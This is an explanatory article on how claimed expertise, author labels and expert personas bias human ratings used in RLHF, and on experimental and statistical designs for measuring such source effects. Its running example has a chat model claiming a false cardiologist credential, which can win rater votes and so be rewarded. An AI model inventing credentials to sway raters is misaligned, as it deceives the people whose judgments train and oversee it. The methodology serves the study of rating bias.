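# How claimed expertise and persona affect human ratings of AI answers in RLHF

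## What preference ratings are and how a source can affect them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chat models on human judgments of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two or more replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is recorded as a preference label, and developers use many thousands of these labels to train the model towards the kind of answer raters pick. Raters are supposed to judge the answer, but they may also respond to who seems to have written it. Psychological research going back to the 1950s gives good reason to expect this.

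Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to stop taking a beta-blocker, a common heart drug, because it makes them tired. Two answers both explain that stopping suddenly can make heart rate and blood pressure rebound, advise asking the prescriber about tapering the dose, and list the same warning signs, but only one begins "As a cardiologist with 20 years of experience". If raters choose that answer 55 times in 100, the excess over an even split is a source effect, meaning a change in ratings due to a source cue while the substance stays fixed. A source cue is anything that suggests who an answer comes from and how expert that source is. If one answer had lost votes because it left out the warning about stopping suddenly, that would be a content effect.

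### From a choice to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a language model it had already tuned on answers written by people. The part of the process that involved ratings then had three steps.

They first collected preference labels from about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give 36). Next they fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. They adjusted it until the answers that raters preferred tended to score higher than the ones they passed over. Finally they trained the chat model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the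 reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This last step uses the reward model's scores in place of the raters' judgments, so anything that swayed the raters can affect the chat model only through those scores.

The usual link between votes and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and identifies with the economist's binary logit:

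P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives A about 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers search for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula doesn't include the reasons for a vote, so a vote for the cardiologist's answer raises its score whether the rater was impressed by the advice or by the cardiologist's career.

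For the purpose of thinking about source cues, it helps to split the gap in two:

score A − score B = content part + source part

In the beta-blocker pair, the content part is zero. If the credential is worth 0.2, then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), which is 0.55, so raters would choose the cardiologist's answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. The same 0.2 has a much smaller effect when the answers differ a lot in quality. If the cardiologist's answer were already ahead by 2 on content, its share would rise only from 88% to 90%. If its content were worse by 0.2, the credential would cancel the difference, and raters would split evenly between a better answer and a worse one. The 0.2 is therefore perhaps most useful as a measure of how much quality the credential can replace.

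Whether 0.2 is a lot depends partly on training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that training against the scores can magnify a small gap. A single vote combines the effects of substance and source, so separating them requires an experiment that keeps the substance the same. The split also assumes that the source effect is the same size for every rater and every question, which persuasion research gives strong reason to doubt.

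### Why people lean on sources

A source cue conveys what psychologists call source credibility. The classic work divides credibility into expertise (whether the person knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the person would be honest about it). *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies this division to health chatbots. The phrase "As a cardiologist" mostly signals expertise, though readers may also assume that a doctor has good intentions.

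Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, with the author or periodical named at the end of each. The same article was attributed to a trusted source in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. For example, an article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could be built at that time was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. After subtracting shifts in the opposite direction, students moved towards an article's position in 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. They learned about as much either way, answering 84% of quiz items correctly when the source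 was credible and 81.5% when it was not.

Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in the article justified the author's conclusion. This is a judgment about the quality of a text, so it is closer to a preference label than opinion change is. Among students who already agreed with the conclusion, 71.7% called it justified when the article carried the credible name and 51.2% when it carried the less credible one. Among those who disagreed or had no view, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. The groups were small (43 to 79 judgments each), so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

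Unlike the cardiologist example, Hovland and Weiss's study compared a trusted source with a distrusted one and had no unsigned article, so they could not tell how much Oppenheimer raised the ratings and how much *Pravda* lowered them. They attributed the difference mainly to students rejecting the distrusted source, so a credential may have less effect when compared with no credential at all. The gap in opinion had disappeared after four weeks, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. This fading does little to help RLHF, because raters judge answers immediately and their labels don't change afterward.

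A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), pooled 53 data sets with about 4,500 participants. On average, messages from credible sources were more persuasive than the same kind of message from non-credible ones by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. The advantage was 0.75 where people had no prior opinion on the topic and no deep knowledge of it, and 0.24 where they had both. A lay rater reading about beta-blockers is probably nearer the first group. These figures can't be used directly as the source part of the Bradley-Terry formula, because they measure agreement with a message and not a choice between two answers. They may also overstate the typical effect, because the meta-analysis included only experiments in which participants had demonstrably noticed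 the difference in credibility.

The standard explanation for why knowledge matters so much is that people can be persuaded in two ways. They either work through the arguments (the central route) or go by a simple cue, such as who is talking (the peripheral route). Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested what determines which route people take. They played 145 Missouri undergraduates a recording in favour of compulsory final exams for graduating students. The recording gave either strong arguments (data from other universities) or weak ones (a friend of the author's who took such an exam and got a good job). The students were told that the text came from either a national commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. They were also led to believe that the exams might start either next year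 or in ten years, long after they had left.

Students with something at stake responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Students with nothing at stake gave more weight to the source, and only they agreed significantly more when the source was an expert. The difference in the effect of expertise between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (p < .05), so the experiment alone would be weak evidence, but it fits a wider pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found a similar result for the likability of the speaker and explained it by people's use of rules of thumb. In the case of expertise, people learn from experience that what experts say is usually true, and they rely on this rule when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. The rule saves work but leads people to accept more bad conclusions and reject more good ones.

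Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, add that even a motivated person may have to rely on the source if they lack the ability to judge the message. In preference labelling, lack of ability seems harder to fix than lack of motivation. A developer can pay raters well, screen them and tell them to read carefully, but a conscientious rater with no medical training will still not know whether the tapering advice is sound. Time pressure makes this worse. Petty and Cacioppo also report mixed results on expertise. Some experiments found that experts persuaded more, some found no difference, and a few found that experts persuaded less. A developer therefore can't assume that the source part is positive for a given rating task without measuring it.

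### Where a cue can sit

An author label is a source cue that the interface shows beside the answer, such as "written by a physician". *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports an online experiment in which a professional title in the sender's display name changed how credible people found a medical post. The effect did not differ between the two kinds of professional title, and adding a link to a scientific source made no significant difference. Liu and Zhang showed their 491 participants no AI answer, but describing a health chatbot as a professional model rather than a general-purpose one still made people more willing to use it and lowered the risk they saw in it. Neither study asked anyone to choose between two answers, but both show that a few words about the source can change an evaluation when there is little or nothing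 else to evaluate.

A credential claim is part of the answer itself, as in the cardiologist's opening line. It often comes from an expert persona, a professional role that the model is instructed to take ("you are an experienced cardiologist"). The persona may also lead the model to pick different facts or write in a clipped clinical tone, so a rater who prefers the persona's answer may be responding to the content, the tone or the claim. The claim's position could matter too, since credential claims usually come at the beginning of an answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has an outsized influence on the rater's choice, among the known hazards of preference data.

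Some answers claim no expertise but sound expert because they use technical vocabulary, state things without hedging or cite papers. Raters draw conclusions about the author from the text. In the exam experiment, students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale after hearing strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Changing the named source moved that rating only from 5.7 to 6.8. Much of what raters infer from the text is sound, since people who know a subject tend to argue better. Confidence is a less reliable sign, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward it even when the answer is wrong. Citations are harder to classify because raters who open them can judge them as ordinary content, while other raters see only a sign of scholarship.

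The location of a cue also affects what the reward model can learn from it, because the model's input is the prompt and the answer. A credential claim or a confident tone is part of that text, so the model can learn to score it directly. An author label on the rater's screen normally is not, so when the label sways a vote, the model learns to associate that vote with features of the text instead.

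### When relying on a source is reasonable

A rater can still have good reason to trust a cardiologist over an anonymous forum poster. Suppose their answers contradict each other, exactly one is right, and the rater cannot tell which. Suppose also, with made-up figures, that cardiologists get such questions right 90% of the time and forum posters 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. The odds that the cardiologist is the one who is right are then 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. The credential is therefore good evidence, and a rater who relies on it is not necessarily reasoning badly, even when the cardiologist turns out to be wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to such cues, notes that a source with a stated accuracy of 90% can reasonably look more informative than one at 20%, even if the experimenter has attached both to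 a wrong option.

A credential is evidence that an answer is correct only if the rater still has some doubt about the content and the credential is real. Once the rater has checked every claim in the answer, the author's training gives no further evidence about whether those claims are correct. A chat model has no medical licence and has not spent 20 years on a ward. It can claim such credentials just as easily when its advice is bad as when it is good, so the claim provides none of the evidence that a true credential would. The claim is also false, so a rater whose instructions put truthfulness first has a reason to mark the cardiologist's version down, even though the medical advice is the same.

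Whether a source effect counts as an error depends on what the label is meant to record, and developers differ on this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' own judgment, in which case favouring a credential is a mistake if the designers would not have favoured it. They may provide evidence about some fact, such as whether medical advice is correct, in which case a true credential can help, while an invented one only adds noise or bias. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how models should answer. In this last role, if people simply like being addressed by a doctor, that preference is a legitimate part of what the label records. But deferring to the preference is awkward if it depends on believing that a real doctor wrote the answer, because many raters would presumably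 drop it on learning the truth.

A single project can use different standards at different stages. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Raters might therefore accept an invented career as reassuring under the first instructions and mark it as false under the second. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that labelling protocols tend to leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the raters are experts in the field, and rely on the reward model to learn the relevant factors from the votes. Researchers on such a project could measure a source part of 0.2 quite precisely but would have no written standard for calling it a mistake, unless the credential was false.

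## How source effects are separated from the effect of content

The win rate of answers that claim a credential does not measure a source effect, because those answers may also differ from others in length, tone and accuracy, and they probably respond to different questions. To separate these effects, researchers can run an experiment, or adjust existing votes statistically if those are all they have. The evidence is weaker the more the rest of the text varies with the credential claim.

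### Identical text with randomly assigned labels

The strongest design keeps the answer the same and changes only the author label. A computer assigns the labels at random, so any difference in average ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the labels. Researchers don't have to measure the quality of the answers, since it is the same in every group.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues had 505 American participants rate the logical accuracy of comments on news stories. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together, while a control group read nothing about the author. Each person saw 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and stories paired with a fallacious comment for some participants were paired with a sound one for others. The labels changed the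 ratings of fallacious comments but hardly affected those of sound ones. Testing only sound comments would therefore have shown no source effect on accuracy ratings, while testing only fallacious ones might have led the researchers to conclude that labels sway every judgment.

Another reason to include wrong answers is that in preference labelling, a credential that leads raters to choose a wrong answer over a right one trains the model on bad advice, though it does little harm if it only sways the choice between two equally good answers. A test of the cardiologist label therefore needs a wrong answer too, such as one telling the patient to stop the beta-blocker at once, and the label has to appear on it as often as on the right one. If the label appeared only on right answers, raters might have chosen them because they recognised good advice, not because of the label.

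Random assignment doesn't help if the labels differ in more than the source they name. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Participants who favoured the first may have been responding to a human author, to a famous one, or to the word "written" instead of "generated". Plainer labels gave similar results, but were tested only with AI models as raters, so it is still unclear which of these affected people. Similarly, if one answer is labelled as a cardiologist's and the other has no label, raters may prefer the first because the label makes it look more official. Labelling the other answer "written by a forum member",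 for example, would make both look equally official, but the experiment would then compare a cardiologist with a forum member instead of an unnamed source.

The text may also reveal its real source. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between search results, the researchers replaced every mention of the original website in an item's title and summary with neutral wording, and displayed the assigned source only in the address field. They then presented each pair four times, with the true and the swapped sources, each in both orders. Every item appeared once with each source in each position, which also cancels any tendency to favour the first item. Human raters would soon recognise a repeated pair, so a study of people would have to spread the four versions across different raters.

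### A swap design worked through

Since most preference labels record a choice between two answers, the most useful version of the experiment moves the credential from one answer to the other. Suppose that raters compare two answers to the beta-blocker question and that A is somewhat better, with a content part of 0.3 in its favour. A cardiologist label is worth 0.2. One group of raters sees the label on A, another sees no label, and a third sees it on B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these shares:

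| Credential shown on | Score gap (A − B) | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 62.2% |
| neither | 0.3 | 57.4% |
| B | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 52.5% |

The researchers observe only the shares and have to work backwards. For a share p, they calculate the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the Bradley-Terry formula and returns the score gap. The two outer groups give 0.5 and 0.1, and from these follow both parts:

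content part = (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3

source part = (0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two answers, A and B, and the credential is attached to A in one group and to B in the other. Adding A's lead over B in the two groups cancels the effect of the credential, because it helped A in one group and B in the other. To isolate the credential's effect, subtract A's lead in the second group from its lead in the first, which cancels the effect of content because the answers were the same in both groups.

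Neither calculation uses the group that saw no label, which instead serves as a check on the assumption that the two parts simply add together. If they do, the unlabeled group's log-odds should fall halfway between those of the other two groups. They would fall elsewhere if, for instance, the credential helped the weaker answer more than the stronger one.

Haverals and Martin's experiment has this form, except that in the outer groups both texts carried a label. They asked 556 people which passage better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were reversed. The log-odds are −0.09 and 0.47, so the content part is 0.19 in favour of GPT-4's passage and the source part is 0.28 in favour of whichever passage had the human label. On these figures, people who saw no labels should have chosen GPT-4's passage 54.7% of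 the time. They chose it 55.3% of the time, so the two parts were approximately additive in this experiment.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but its results fit the check less well. In the summarisation task, the results from the two labelled groups imply that human summaries should win 40.8% of the votes when unlabelled, but they won 45.0%. The source effect may not have been the same size for both summaries. But the unlabelled group also had to guess which text a human had written before choosing the better one. This made them think about authorship, so their votes are a doubtful baseline. Haverals and Martin avoided this problem by keeping all mention of AI out of their unlabelled condition.

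When both texts carry a label, the source part is the difference between the two labels' effects. It can't show whether "human" raised a text's rating or "AI" lowered it, and the unlabelled group doesn't help because it gives only the content part. Hovland and Weiss had the same problem with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Labelling only one of the two answers, as in the cardiologist example, avoids this problem.

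### How many votes it takes

The cardiologist label moves A's share by 9.7 percentage points between the outer groups, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide in a small experiment. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of votes needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

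With p₁ = 0.622 and p₂ = 0.525, each outer group needs about 400 votes. Comparing the first group with the unlabelled one would take about 1,600 votes per group, because that difference is half as large. Needing fewer votes is a good reason to move the credential between the answers instead of just adding it to one of them.

Four hundred votes per group are enough to detect the effect but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the source part would run from about 0.06 to 0.34, so the credential's effect might be very small or larger than the effect of the difference in quality. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many votes. A team with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest effect it could reliably detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for model evaluations. With 100 votes per group, that would be about 0.4.

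The formula also assumes that every vote is independent. In practice each rater judges many pairs and brings the same tastes to all of them. The correction is a multiplier known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (votes per rater − 1) × intra-rater correlation

The intra-rater correlation measures how much more alike two votes are when they come from the same person. If each rater gives 20 votes and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the required sample rises from 400 to about 780 votes per group, or 39 raters. Twenty votes per rater is realistic. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 judgments by 544 readers, about 20 each, with standard errors that allow for correlation among each reader's judgments.

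Votes on related questions can be correlated too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared language models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. It found a median correlation within subjects of only 0.001, but a median design effect of 1.88 because each subject had so many questions. The design effect for one pair of models was 31.5. A cardiologist label might similarly affect ratings much more on questions about heart drugs than on questions about diet. Collecting more votes on the same few questions doesn't solve this. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. By the same formula, ten times as many questions would have lowered it to about 4.2%.

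### Separate or side-by-side presentation

Anyone who sees the same text twice under different labels is likely to guess the experiment's purpose. Haverals and Martin therefore kept each participant in a single label condition. This design requires more raters, because differences between people add noise to the comparison between labels. Their participants still judged two texts side by side, as most preference raters do.

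Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated 32 comments one at a time, all with the same label. The label gave them no reason to prefer one comment to another, so the design may understate the label's effect when an expert's answer appears next to a layperson's. The results are also points on a scale, which can't be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers could instead show two identical answers side by side with different labels and require raters to choose one. The label would then be the only basis for the choice, which would probably exaggerate its effect in ordinary labelling. Swapping the labels between two different answers comes closest to the ordinary task.

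### Crossing the actual author with the stated author

A second design uses real answers from two kinds of author and varies the author label independently of who wrote them. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 patients' questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read a single reply and was told, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. This design allows the source effect to be compared with the effect of a real difference between texts. On a five-point scale of empathy, the physician label raised ratings by 0.30 points, and actual authorship by ChatGPT raised them by 1.02. The label had a similar effect on both kinds of reply.

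The second figure is hard to interpret because real authors differ in many ways at once. Ruben and colleagues had trained coders, who did not know who had written each reply, score the replies on 13 features. The physicians' and ChatGPT's replies differed on 12 of them, and the largest difference was that physicians sounded more rushed. The 1.02 points reflect all these differences together. The estimate for the label avoids this problem because each label appeared on both kinds of reply.

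Researchers can reduce the differences in content between sources by comparing answers that received similar scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) paired each AI judge's own output with another model's only if the judge had already scored them within 0.25 points of each other. Answers matched this way can still differ in ways the rater missed. For example, a lay rater may give a cardiologist's answer and a confident amateur's answer the same blind score even if one is more accurate.

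### Whether raters noticed the label

When a label makes no difference, raters may have seen it and ignored it, or never seen it. Researchers therefore ask participants at the end of the study what the label said, because asking earlier would draw attention to it. In Nahar and colleagues' study, 415 of 505 participants (82%) remembered the label correctly. If 18% of raters missed the cardiologist label and it had no effect on them, a 9.7-point swing among the others would shrink to 8.0 points overall.

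Excluding people who answer check questions wrongly can distort the results more than keeping them. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and analysed only the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the patient's question accurately and correctly named the stated author. Of these, 978 had read that the author was a physician and 476 that it was a chatbot. If the original groups were equal in size, about 79% of the first group and 38% of the second remained. Many people in the chatbot group must have missed the label, forgotten it or refused to believe it. Those who remained may have been more attentive, or readier to believe that a chatbot could write such a reply, so the two groups were no longer comparable in the way random assignment had made them. The real author made little difference to who remained (246 against 230 in the chatbot group), which is somewhat reassuring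 because it suggests that the text itself did not cause the exclusions.

Nahar and colleagues handled this better by keeping everyone in the main analysis and then repeating it with only the 415 who had remembered the label. Their finding about fallacies held in the second analysis too. Researchers can also divide the overall effect by the share of people who noticed the label, which brings 8.0 points back to 9.7. This keeps the random groups intact, but it assumes that a label cannot influence people who don't recall it later. That assumption is questionable because people may take in a label without much thought.

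### Adding or removing a credential claim

Researchers can't vary a credential claim without changing the text, so the third design aims to change as little as possible. The safest edit is to add a fixed opening that states a credential to a random half of the answers and leave every later word alone. Even this makes those answers longer, so a careful study would give the other half an opening of the same length without a credential. The credential can also change how the rest of the answer reads. For example, "I would taper the dose" sounds like a clinical recommendation after a credential but may sound like a guess without one.

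Expert personas are harder to test in this way because the expertise is spread through the wording. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, and the rewrite tends to change too much. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a model added jargon to a plain sentence saying that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The new version includes the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". It is also 15 words long instead of nine and adds a claim about mechanisms, so a rater could prefer or reject it for any of these reasons.

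In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how a feature of an answer affects a reward model's score by rewriting the answer twice, first to change the feature and then to restore it, and comparing the two rewrites. They tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

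The method works if the unwanted changes are the same whether the model adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. For credentials, the first condition is doubtful. A model asked to add a medical career may also cut the hedges and adopt a clinical tone, and when asked to remove the career it may not put the hedges back. The score difference between the two rewrites would then include the effect of these changes in tone. Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of removing a feature from answers that have it from the effect of adding it to answers that don't. The two effects may differ because a credential might help little in a medical answer that is already thorough and a lot in a thin one.

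People can also judge the same rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on 100 doubly rewritten pairs for each of five features, including jargon, and took the majority of three votes on each pair. With 100 majority decisions, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so a test of this size would often miss a credential effect of 0.2.

### Text as the treatment in causal inference

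Researchers studying the effect of a feature of a text can usually randomise only which text a person reads, not the feature itself, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out. Randomly assigning raters to read either an answer written under a cardiologist persona or a plain one gives a sound estimate of the effect of the persona answer as a whole. Attributing the difference to the claimed career requires further assumptions about everything else that changed. A partial remedy is to build answers from parts, such as the job title, the years of experience and the citation, and randomise each part. Researchers can then average the effect of the title over the combinations it appeared in, but the average depends on which combinations they chose to include.

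More often, researchers try to adjust for the unwanted changes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, altered a language model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one chosen feature of its text. They warn that such steering is rarely "surgical", so they adjust for the rest of the text using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to summarise a document. But a good embedding also records the treatment, which is the feature they changed on purpose. If the treatment is a claimed credential, adjusting for the embedding also adjusts for the credential, and no comparable answers without it remain.

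Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show that few answers can be compared when the embedding reveals the treatment. If a classifier can tell from the embedding whether an answer claims a credential and is wrong only 1% of the time, their bound implies that no more than 10% of the answers have between a 10% and a 90% chance of claiming one. Almost all the others have no close counterpart in the other group. The paper recommends deleting or masking the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding, which is easy for "As a cardiologist" and harder for a confident tone. Feldman and colleagues instead subtract from the embedding whatever the treatment can predict. Neubrander and colleagues object to removing every trace of the treatment, because some traces, such as the topic, may also influence the votes and so should be adjusted for.

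Probably no method of adjusting for the rest of the text is perfect. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off between representing the rest of the text faithfully and keeping texts with and without the studied feature comparable, and offers measures of how far an omitted feature could shift the result. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a newer approach by Imai and Nakamura, in which a generative model produces the texts and its internal representation is used to make the adjustment. For a simple credential claim, using a fixed opening sentence avoids most of these difficulties.

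### Regression on votes already collected

Developers already have large stores of votes, and a fourth design looks for source effects in these without a new experiment. The best-known version is the "style control" that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, developed for a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. The leaderboard estimates a strength for each model with a Bradley-Terry regression, and Li and colleagues added terms for style:

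log-odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The coefficient γ measures how strongly a difference in style is associated with winning, after the regression accounts for which models wrote the answers. LMSYS (2024) published the first version that August, covering length, headers, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word pieces) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered most. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, has a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

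The same equation could include a credential cue, coded as 1 if only A claims a credential, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. γ would then estimate the source part. It would equal the 0.2 from the swap design if answers with credentials were no better or worse than other answers by the same models, apart from differences the regression measures. Researchers can't guarantee this with votes from ordinary use. Li and colleagues call their own analysis observational and note that step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better.

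The user's request can also bias the regression. When Arena added emoji and tone to the equation, a method it calls *sentiment control*, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Credential claims may likewise appear mostly when users have asked the model to play a doctor, and those users would naturally prefer the answer that does.

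Adding more controls does not always help. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a similar regression to estimate what an AI judge's preference would be if both answers had the same length. If an expert persona wins votes partly because its answers are longer, adjusting for length removes that part of its effect. The adjustment helps isolate the effect of the claimed career, but it would understate the persona's overall effect on ratings.

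A cue may matter more for some questions or models than for others. Mixed-effects models account for this by estimating both the average effect and how much it varies between groups. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* fits one to 12,249 votes about answers to scientific questions and lets the effect of citations vary by subject, type of question and pair of models. It reports effects as percentage-point changes in the chance of winning, which are easier to interpret than log-odds. The regression also adjusts for length and for how much of an answer's content is missing from the other answer. That second adjustment measures overlap in meaning but not correctness, so if a cue tends to accompany correct answers, the regression could still attribute the effect of their accuracy to the cue.

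*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. An AI model picks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the researchers calculate how far those picks agree with human votes beyond chance. On general leaderboard data, making more confident statements and being more factually correct correlate with winning almost equally, so raters may be rewarding confidence itself or only the correctness that accompanies it. Findeis and colleagues state that they cannot establish causality. Raw comparisons like this can greatly misstate a trait's effect. When Reber and colleagues compared reward scores for longer and shorter answers, the raw difference was much bigger than the effect they estimated by rewriting answers. They suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

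The weakest evidence comes from sorting blind votes by who the rater thought had written each answer. Zhu and colleagues found that guesses and preferences in their unlabelled group were associated far more strongly than chance would explain. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators preferred human text when they could recognise it, and suggests a bias towards fellow humans. The study had only two or three annotators for some languages, and people who are good at spotting human text may also be careful readers who like it for other reasons.

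Raters' opinion of a text can also affect their guess about who wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Similarly, strong arguments made the students in the exam experiment think better of the speaker's qualifications. If raters guessed that a cardiologist had written the answers they chose, the sorted votes would look the same whether they chose those answers because they sounded expert or credited them to an expert because they liked them.

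## Labels that name the author of an answer

If readers trust advice more when it is labelled "physician" than when it is labelled "AI chatbot", the reason could be the physician's training or the fact that a physician is human. Most recent experiments with author labels compare a human expert with an AI, so their results don't separate the two effects. The difference matters for preference labelling because nearly all the answers come from AI models, and a label such as "medical AI" could suggest expertise without suggesting a person.

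### Expert or human

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, varied the two separately. They showed 199 British adults short arguments on a medical, a financial and a political question, all written by GPT-4. For the medical question, participants read a conversation in which Diane shows Robert a post recommending Celunova, an invented drug for stomach problems. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take it. Depending on the group, the post came from an average UK citizen, a medical doctor, an AI, or an AI trained on medical data. The other two topics had matching sources, and the average ratings were:

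| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

The professional scored significantly higher than both AI sources on every topic. On the medical question, the average citizen also scored significantly higher than both, though few people would expect an average citizen to know more about drugs than an AI trained on medical data.

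Expertise made no significant difference, either between the two human sources or between the two AIs. This is only weak evidence that expertise has no effect, because with about 50 people per label, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, nearly twice the largest difference between the human sources. The expert source scored higher than the non-expert one in every case, and the difference between the human sources was about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the 0.35 to 0.42 in Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis.

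The story may also have weakened the labels' effect. Teigen and colleagues point out that Robert hears about the post from another person, and that Diane has already told him to take the drug. Participants were also predicting someone else's reaction rather than judging an answer themselves. The kind of argument mattered more than the expert labels did. Under the plain AI label, a medical argument based on statistics scored 73.7 and one based on a patient's story scored 47.9.

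Without an unlabelled version for comparison, these ratings can't show whether the human labels raised scores or the AI labels lowered them. *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, by Beckmann, Link and Bachl, included one. The study showed 1,029 people in Germany a text from German health authorities on how influenza vaccination reduces a person's own risk. For three groups, a line under the text named the author as STIKO (Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination), ChatGPT, or STIKO with ChatGPT. A fourth group saw no author.

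On a five-point scale of argument strength, the text scored 0.40 points higher under STIKO's name than under ChatGPT's. Without a label, it scored 0.22 points higher than under ChatGPT's name, so more than half of the gap came from the ChatGPT label lowering the rating. STIKO's name added the remaining 0.18 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hovland and Weiss had similarly attributed most of their effect to students rejecting the distrusted source.

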